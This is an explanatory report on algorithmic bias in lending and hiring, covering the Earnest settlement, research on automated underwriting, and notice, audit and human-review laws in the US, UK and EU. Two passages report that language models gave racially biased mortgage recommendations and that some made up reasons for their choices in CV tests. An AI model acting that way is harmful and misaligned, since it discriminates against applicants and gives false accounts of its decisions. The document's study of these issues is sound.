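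The new rule still prohibits lenders from designing or applying a neutral factor as a proxy to intentionally disadvantage a protected group. Campbell alleged that Earnest knew or should have known that its practices were unlawful, but not that it chose the college default rate to exclude Black or Hispanic applicants. The same model would therefore probably not violate ECOA on the CFPB's current reading. Campbell brought her case under Massachusetts consumer protection law but based part of it on ECOA violations. A state bringing a similar case now would have to rely more on its own law. Mortgage applicants can still use the Fair Housing Act, but it doesn't cover student loans.

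Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first on 27 May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test for discrimination, so they have a commercial interest in the old rule as well as relevant expertise. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. The publication expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other lawsuit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

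The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). But in November the Federal Reserve, which supervises many banks, warned that rent and employment records used in lending can act as proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

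### Whether people lend more fairly

Earnest's underwriters also treated applicants inconsistently, according to the settlement document. Until 2018 they could in practice override the model's recommendations on both approvals and interest rates. A written policy listed many factors over five pages but did not explain how to weigh them. An underwriter could give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. Applicants with similar finances sometimes got different outcomes, and employees discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages. Earnest had no standard way of recording why underwriters made exceptions, so it could not easily check for a pattern.

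Campbell alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate past refinancing decisions. If so, any favouritism in those decisions could carry over to every application.

Research on mortgages gives some support to automation. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) separates discrimination from risk by using the fees that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge lenders. These two government-backed companies guarantee many US mortgages against default, and they base the fee on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Lenders therefore have no reason linked to default risk to charge one borrower more than another in the same fee category.

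Black and Latino borrowers still paid more. In a 2019 version of the study, the gap was 0.079 percentage points on loans to buy a home, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan. In that version, the gap was about 40% smaller at lenders that relied on algorithms, a figure that supporters of automation often quote. But in the final version, the gaps were similar at both types of lender for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller at algorithmic lenders only for some loans insured by another government body. A lender can still program its software to charge more where customers are less likely to shop around.

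Automation had a clearer benefit in the US government's pandemic loans to small businesses. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) found in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* that banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their loan processing. Automation made small loans cheaper to process and took some decisions away from biased employees. However, the government carried the risk of default, so the banks did not need to predict who would repay, and the finding is weak evidence about credit scores.

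Replacing a simple model with a complex one can also benefit racial groups unequally. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used data on millions of US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013 to predict defaults, first with logistic regression and then with a machine learning model that can combine factors in more complex ways. The second model predicted defaults better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from it. In a simulated market, it slightly narrowed the gaps between groups in who got a loan but widened the gaps in interest rates. The main cause was the model's greater flexibility in relating ordinary financial facts to default, rather than an ability to infer borrowers' race, so removing proxies for race would not have closed most of the gap.

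General language models can also assess loan applications. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues took 1,000 real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score to produce 6,000 versions. They asked several companies' models whether to approve each loan and at what rate. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher rates than otherwise identical white applicants. In the main test, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant. At a low credit score of 640, the model approved about 95% of white applicants and fewer than 80% of Black applicants.

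Adding an instruction to avoid bias eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. But the prompt stated each applicant's race, and an instruction may work less well when the model infers race from a college or an address. The models tested are also more than two years old, and newer ones often slightly favour Black candidates in hiring tests. A lender would therefore need to run its own test.

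Language models also make it harder to write accurate adverse action notices. They can produce a fluent reason for a refusal, but in tests on CVs some models made up reasons for arbitrary choices. If a model gives high debts as its reason for refusing a loan, the lender can test this by lowering the debts in the application and running the model again several times. If the model keeps refusing, the debts were probably not the main reason, and a notice that named them could break the law.

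## Laws that require notice, audits or human review

US lenders have to explain why they refuse credit, but most US employers can reject an applicant without giving a reason. Newer laws in the US and Europe may require an organisation to do one or more of three things: tell people that it uses software, have the software tested for bias, and provide someone who can reconsider the outcome.

| Law | Notice | Testing | Human review | Start |
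|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Before use | Independent audit every year | None | July 2023 |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act | Yes | None | On request | 5 February 2026 |
| Connecticut, Senate Bill 5 | Yes, from October 2027 | Optional, but it counts as evidence | None | 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Before use and after a refusal | None | On request, if commercially reasonable | 1 January 2027 |
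| California, privacy regulations | Before use, with details on request | Internal risk assessment | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Yes | Supplier's checks before sale | Trained overseers, but not for every case | 2 December 2027 |

Most of these laws apply only if software plays a large enough part in the decision. An organisation can therefore often avoid them by showing, or simply claiming, that a person decides.

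### New York City's bias audits

Employers covered by Local Law 144 must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The definition of a covered tool, which RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) quotes, starts broadly with any computation derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics. But the tool must also produce a simple output, such as a score, that substantially assists or replaces an employer's own judgement. The city's rules limit this to three situations:

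1. The employer relies on the output alone.
2. The output counts for more than any other single factor.
3. The output overrules a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

An employer that gives the score the same weight as the résumé and the interview needs no audit and doesn't have to notify candidates. The employer itself judges how much weight the score carries. If recruiters start with the highest-scoring applications and never reach the rest, the company could still describe the score as one factor among several, even though it determined the outcome for everyone whose application went unread. The law usually doesn't cover simple knockout rules either, because they aren't derived from data.

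If a tool selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates the usual impact ratio from selection rates. If it only gives scores, the auditor uses the median score of everyone in the sample:

scoring rate = group members above the median ÷ group members scored

impact ratio = group's scoring rate ÷ highest scoring rate of any group

The median may be far from the threshold an employer uses. In one invented example, the software scores 500 men and 500 women, and the employer interviews only those who score above 85.

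| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score of 60 | 275 (55%) | 225 (45%) | 0.82 |
| Above the employer's threshold of 85 | 70 (14%) | 30 (6%) | 0.43 |

The employer would publish a ratio of 0.82, above the four-fifths mark, even though women reached interviews at less than half the rate of men. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so it could not test Derek Mobley's claim that Workday's software disadvantages older applicants.

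Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, but rejected applicants' lawyers could use that ratio as evidence. This risk gives employers a strong incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. His auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed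 compliance.

The 17 are only possible violations, and 32 companies are a tiny share of the city's employers. But the size of the gap suggests that the department was missing problems it could have found. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). From outside, an employer that ignores the law looks the same as one that uses no such tool or one whose recruiters make the decisions themselves. To tell them apart, an inspector would need the software's settings and records of how often recruiters departed from its scores.

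Complaints can't easily fill this gap, because applicants who receive no notice don't know they have anything to complain about. The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees.

### Connecticut: testing as evidence

Connecticut encourages employers to test automated tools for bias but does not require an audit. Governor Ned Lamont signed Senate Bill 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Proskauer. Since 1 October, an employer accused of discrimination cannot use the fact that it relied on an automated tool as a defense. The state's human rights commission or a court must also consider "any evidence, or lack of evidence, of anti-bias testing", according to the text quoted by Mondaq. The quality, scope, date and results of the tests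 matter, as does the employer's response to them.

The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) concludes that relying on such a tool is "not an absolute defense". An employer that tested its software well and fixed the problems it found may still be in a better position than one that never tested. This gives employers a reason to run useful tests, such as measuring selection rates at the threshold they actually use, whereas a New York employer complies by publishing the prescribed ratio. But testing matters only once somebody brings a case.

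To do that, an applicant usually needs to know about the tool. Connecticut's notice duty starts on 1 October 2027, a year after the rule on defences. Employers will then have to disclose the tool's trade name, the categories and sources of the personal data it uses, and how the tool assesses that data, according to Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the duty. For violations in its first three months, up to the end of 2027, the attorney general may first give the employer 60 days to correct them.

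Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, also rules out software as an excuse. In a discrimination case, a court must divide fault between the tool's supplier and the organisation using it. The supplier is liable only if the customer used the tool as the supplier intended, marketed or configured it. The law voids contracts that shift one side's liability for its own conduct onto the other. A supplier in Workday's position could still argue that its customers make the decisions, but it could not make them pay for its share of the fault.

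### What a notice tells people

Notice given before a decision can be very general. Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI use in employment decisions since 1 January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). In Colorado, a prominent link near the place where people apply will be enough to meet the notice requirement. Applicants who see it learn that software may play a part in the decision, but not whether it affected their own application.

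Colorado therefore requires a second notice within 30 days of a refusal or a similar adverse outcome. The organisation must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and explain how to correct data and ask for human review. Under the attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026), the notice would also have to give the principal reasons, and referring to "internal standards" would not be specific enough. If a score was a main reason, the notice would have to state it, for example when a tenant pays a double deposit because software scored her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100.

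The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects that the law itself requires only a plain-language description, with further details on request. It also warns that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates, an argument similar to SCHUFA's about its weights. The score is less useful to an applicant than the reasons. She can ask an organisation to correct wrong data, but the law does not require it to correct a score.

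Colorado's law covers employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential public services. It excludes customer service triage and administrative routing, so a company that sorted messages as DWP does would usually not have to notify anyone. It also excludes tools that only summarise information for a person, as long as they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that influences the outcome. A CV summary that lists only facts would be exempt, but one that also says how well the applicant suits the job might not be.

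### California: human involvement as an exit

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. According to the text quoted by Faegre Drinker, involvement counts only if the reviewer meets three conditions:

1. She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
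2. She reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
3. She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This resembles the definition of human review used for the cases above, but does not mention time. The manager in the ICO's case study, who glanced at candidates marked red before rejecting them, would meet the third condition and probably the first, but not the second, so his employer would be covered. A recruiter given one afternoon to review 2,000 applications would also fail the second condition, regardless of her job description.

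Under the regulations, a business owes none of the notices or appeals if a human reviewer meets the test for involvement, as National Law Review points out. The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the definition after Governor Gavin Newsom urged it to avoid stifling the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

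Before using the software, a covered business must explain how it works and what happens to people who opt out. It must also either let people opt out or let them appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business that is hiring needn't offer either if it uses the software solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Most screening tools are marketed as meeting these conditions. Employers using them would still have to give applicants notice and access to information about the decision, but a rejected applicant might have no right to appeal to a person.

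The regulations also leave out many small employers, unlike Colorado's law, which has no minimum size. They apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, process data on at least 100,000 people or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

### Colorado: when agreeing with the software counts

Colorado passed its first law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May. The old law would have required organisations to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, while the new one relies mainly on notice, correction and review. The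 new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. This covers many cases in which a person makes the final choice.

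In August the attorney general asked for comments on two definitions of a trivial factor, set out in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The stricter test would treat almost any output that a decision-maker saw and followed as more than trivial. The looser one would treat an output as trivial if other information played a significantly larger role. Both included a presumption that a score influenced the decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker saw it or received a list screened with it, and the outcome matched the score.

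The interim draft of 6 October uses the looser test but keeps the presumption. If a recruiter sees a low score and rejects the applicant, the employer is covered unless it can show, for instance, that she examined substantial other evidence, understood it and had the authority to decide differently. In Colorado the employer would need evidence of what the recruiter did, while in California it can start from its own view that she was involved.

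After an adverse outcome in a covered case, the person can ask for what the law calls "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, such as the CV itself, know the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output". This definition is the most demanding in any of these laws, but organisations have to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

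Enforcement may be weak here too. Only the attorney general can act on violations of these duties. Until 2030, he must usually allow 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, unless the organisation broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York City's experience suggests that this won't be enough to find many of the organisations that don't disclose their use of automated decisions.

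### The UK: from a ban to a right of review

UK law had the same general ban as Article 22 of the EU's GDPR until 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An employer no longer has to show that automatic rejection is necessary for a contract or that the applicant consented. It can rely on another ordinary legal ground, such as its legitimate interests. According to National Law Review, the stricter rules still apply to special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

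In return, the organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention if they ask. The right to human intervention has no exception for reviews that cost too much. It applies to any decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, including many outside hiring and credit.

The act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. On 31 March, the ICO began consulting on new guidance. What the ICO accepts as meaningful will affect who is offered a review, because an organisation that thinks its staff make the decisions will not offer one. Many of the employers that the ICO contacted in 2025 seem to have wrongly thought that their staff made the decisions.

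### The EU's overseers

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Employers and lenders must assign that oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those staff must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

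The oversight duty does not require anyone to examine each application. An employer might meet it with a small team that monitors rejection rates, reads a sample of applications and intervenes when something looks wrong, while the software rejects most applicants without human review. Such a team could notice a fault that affects every résumé, which a recruiter handling one case at a time might miss, but it would do little for an applicant whose unusual career the model misread. That applicant would have to rely on Article 22, which still applies separately in the EU.

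The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Rules for hiring and credit systems now apply from 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The same regulation gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could help in disputes like Mobley's, where data on applicants' ages are missing.

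### The cost of review, and the reviewer who always agrees

Businesses have fought hardest over Colorado's rules on review. In September, the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a requirement that the reviewer be independent of the original decision-maker, which firms with few staff would struggle to meet (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comment on Colorado ADMT*). The August draft also barred software from assisting in the review, which Crenshaw argued could make reviews extremely slow and expensive for organisations with thousands of refusals. In October, the Chamber added that the state had published no estimate of the costs, and it asked for at least 12 months to prepare (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Technology and banking groups raised similar concerns about timing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For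 Longer Compliance Window*. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

The complaint about timing is reasonable, since the final rules may appear only weeks before they apply. The staff time needed for reviews depends mostly on how many people ask for one. Suppose an employer's software rejects 1,000 applicants for a job and each review takes 15 minutes. If 5% ask, the reviews take 12.5 hours, compared with 250 hours for reviewing everyone rejected. But chatbots make it easy to write a request, and if half asked, the reviews would take 125 hours.

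These hours are wasted if the reviewer approves whatever the software decided. The experiments on hiring recommendations show that this can happen even when reviewers are free to disagree. A rejected applicant then waits weeks for the same answer, and the employer can still say that a person reviewed the decision.

Crenshaw replies that agreement does not prove a review was empty, because a careful reviewer will often reach the same conclusion as accurate software. The August draft treated a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful, and the Chamber worried that regulators would infer the opposite from every confirmation. It has a point, at least for small numbers. Suppose 5% of an employer's automatic rejections are wrong and a careful reviewer catches four in five of these errors. She would overturn 4% of the cases she sees. In 50 reviews, she would have about a 13% chance of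 overturning none:

0.96^50 ≈ 0.13

After 200 reviews, the chance falls to about 0.03%. A regulator should therefore ignore a short run of confirmations, but a long one suggests that either the software makes almost no mistakes or nobody is really checking it.

An employer can check whether a reviewer catches the software's mistakes by mixing in some applications that it knows the software wrongly rejected. It can also have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the score. Colorado's August notice listed such a record as evidence of independence under the stricter test, which the state did not adopt. The looser test, as worded in August, asks whether the reviewer examined other substantial information, so she could see the score first, read the CV with it in mind, and still pass.
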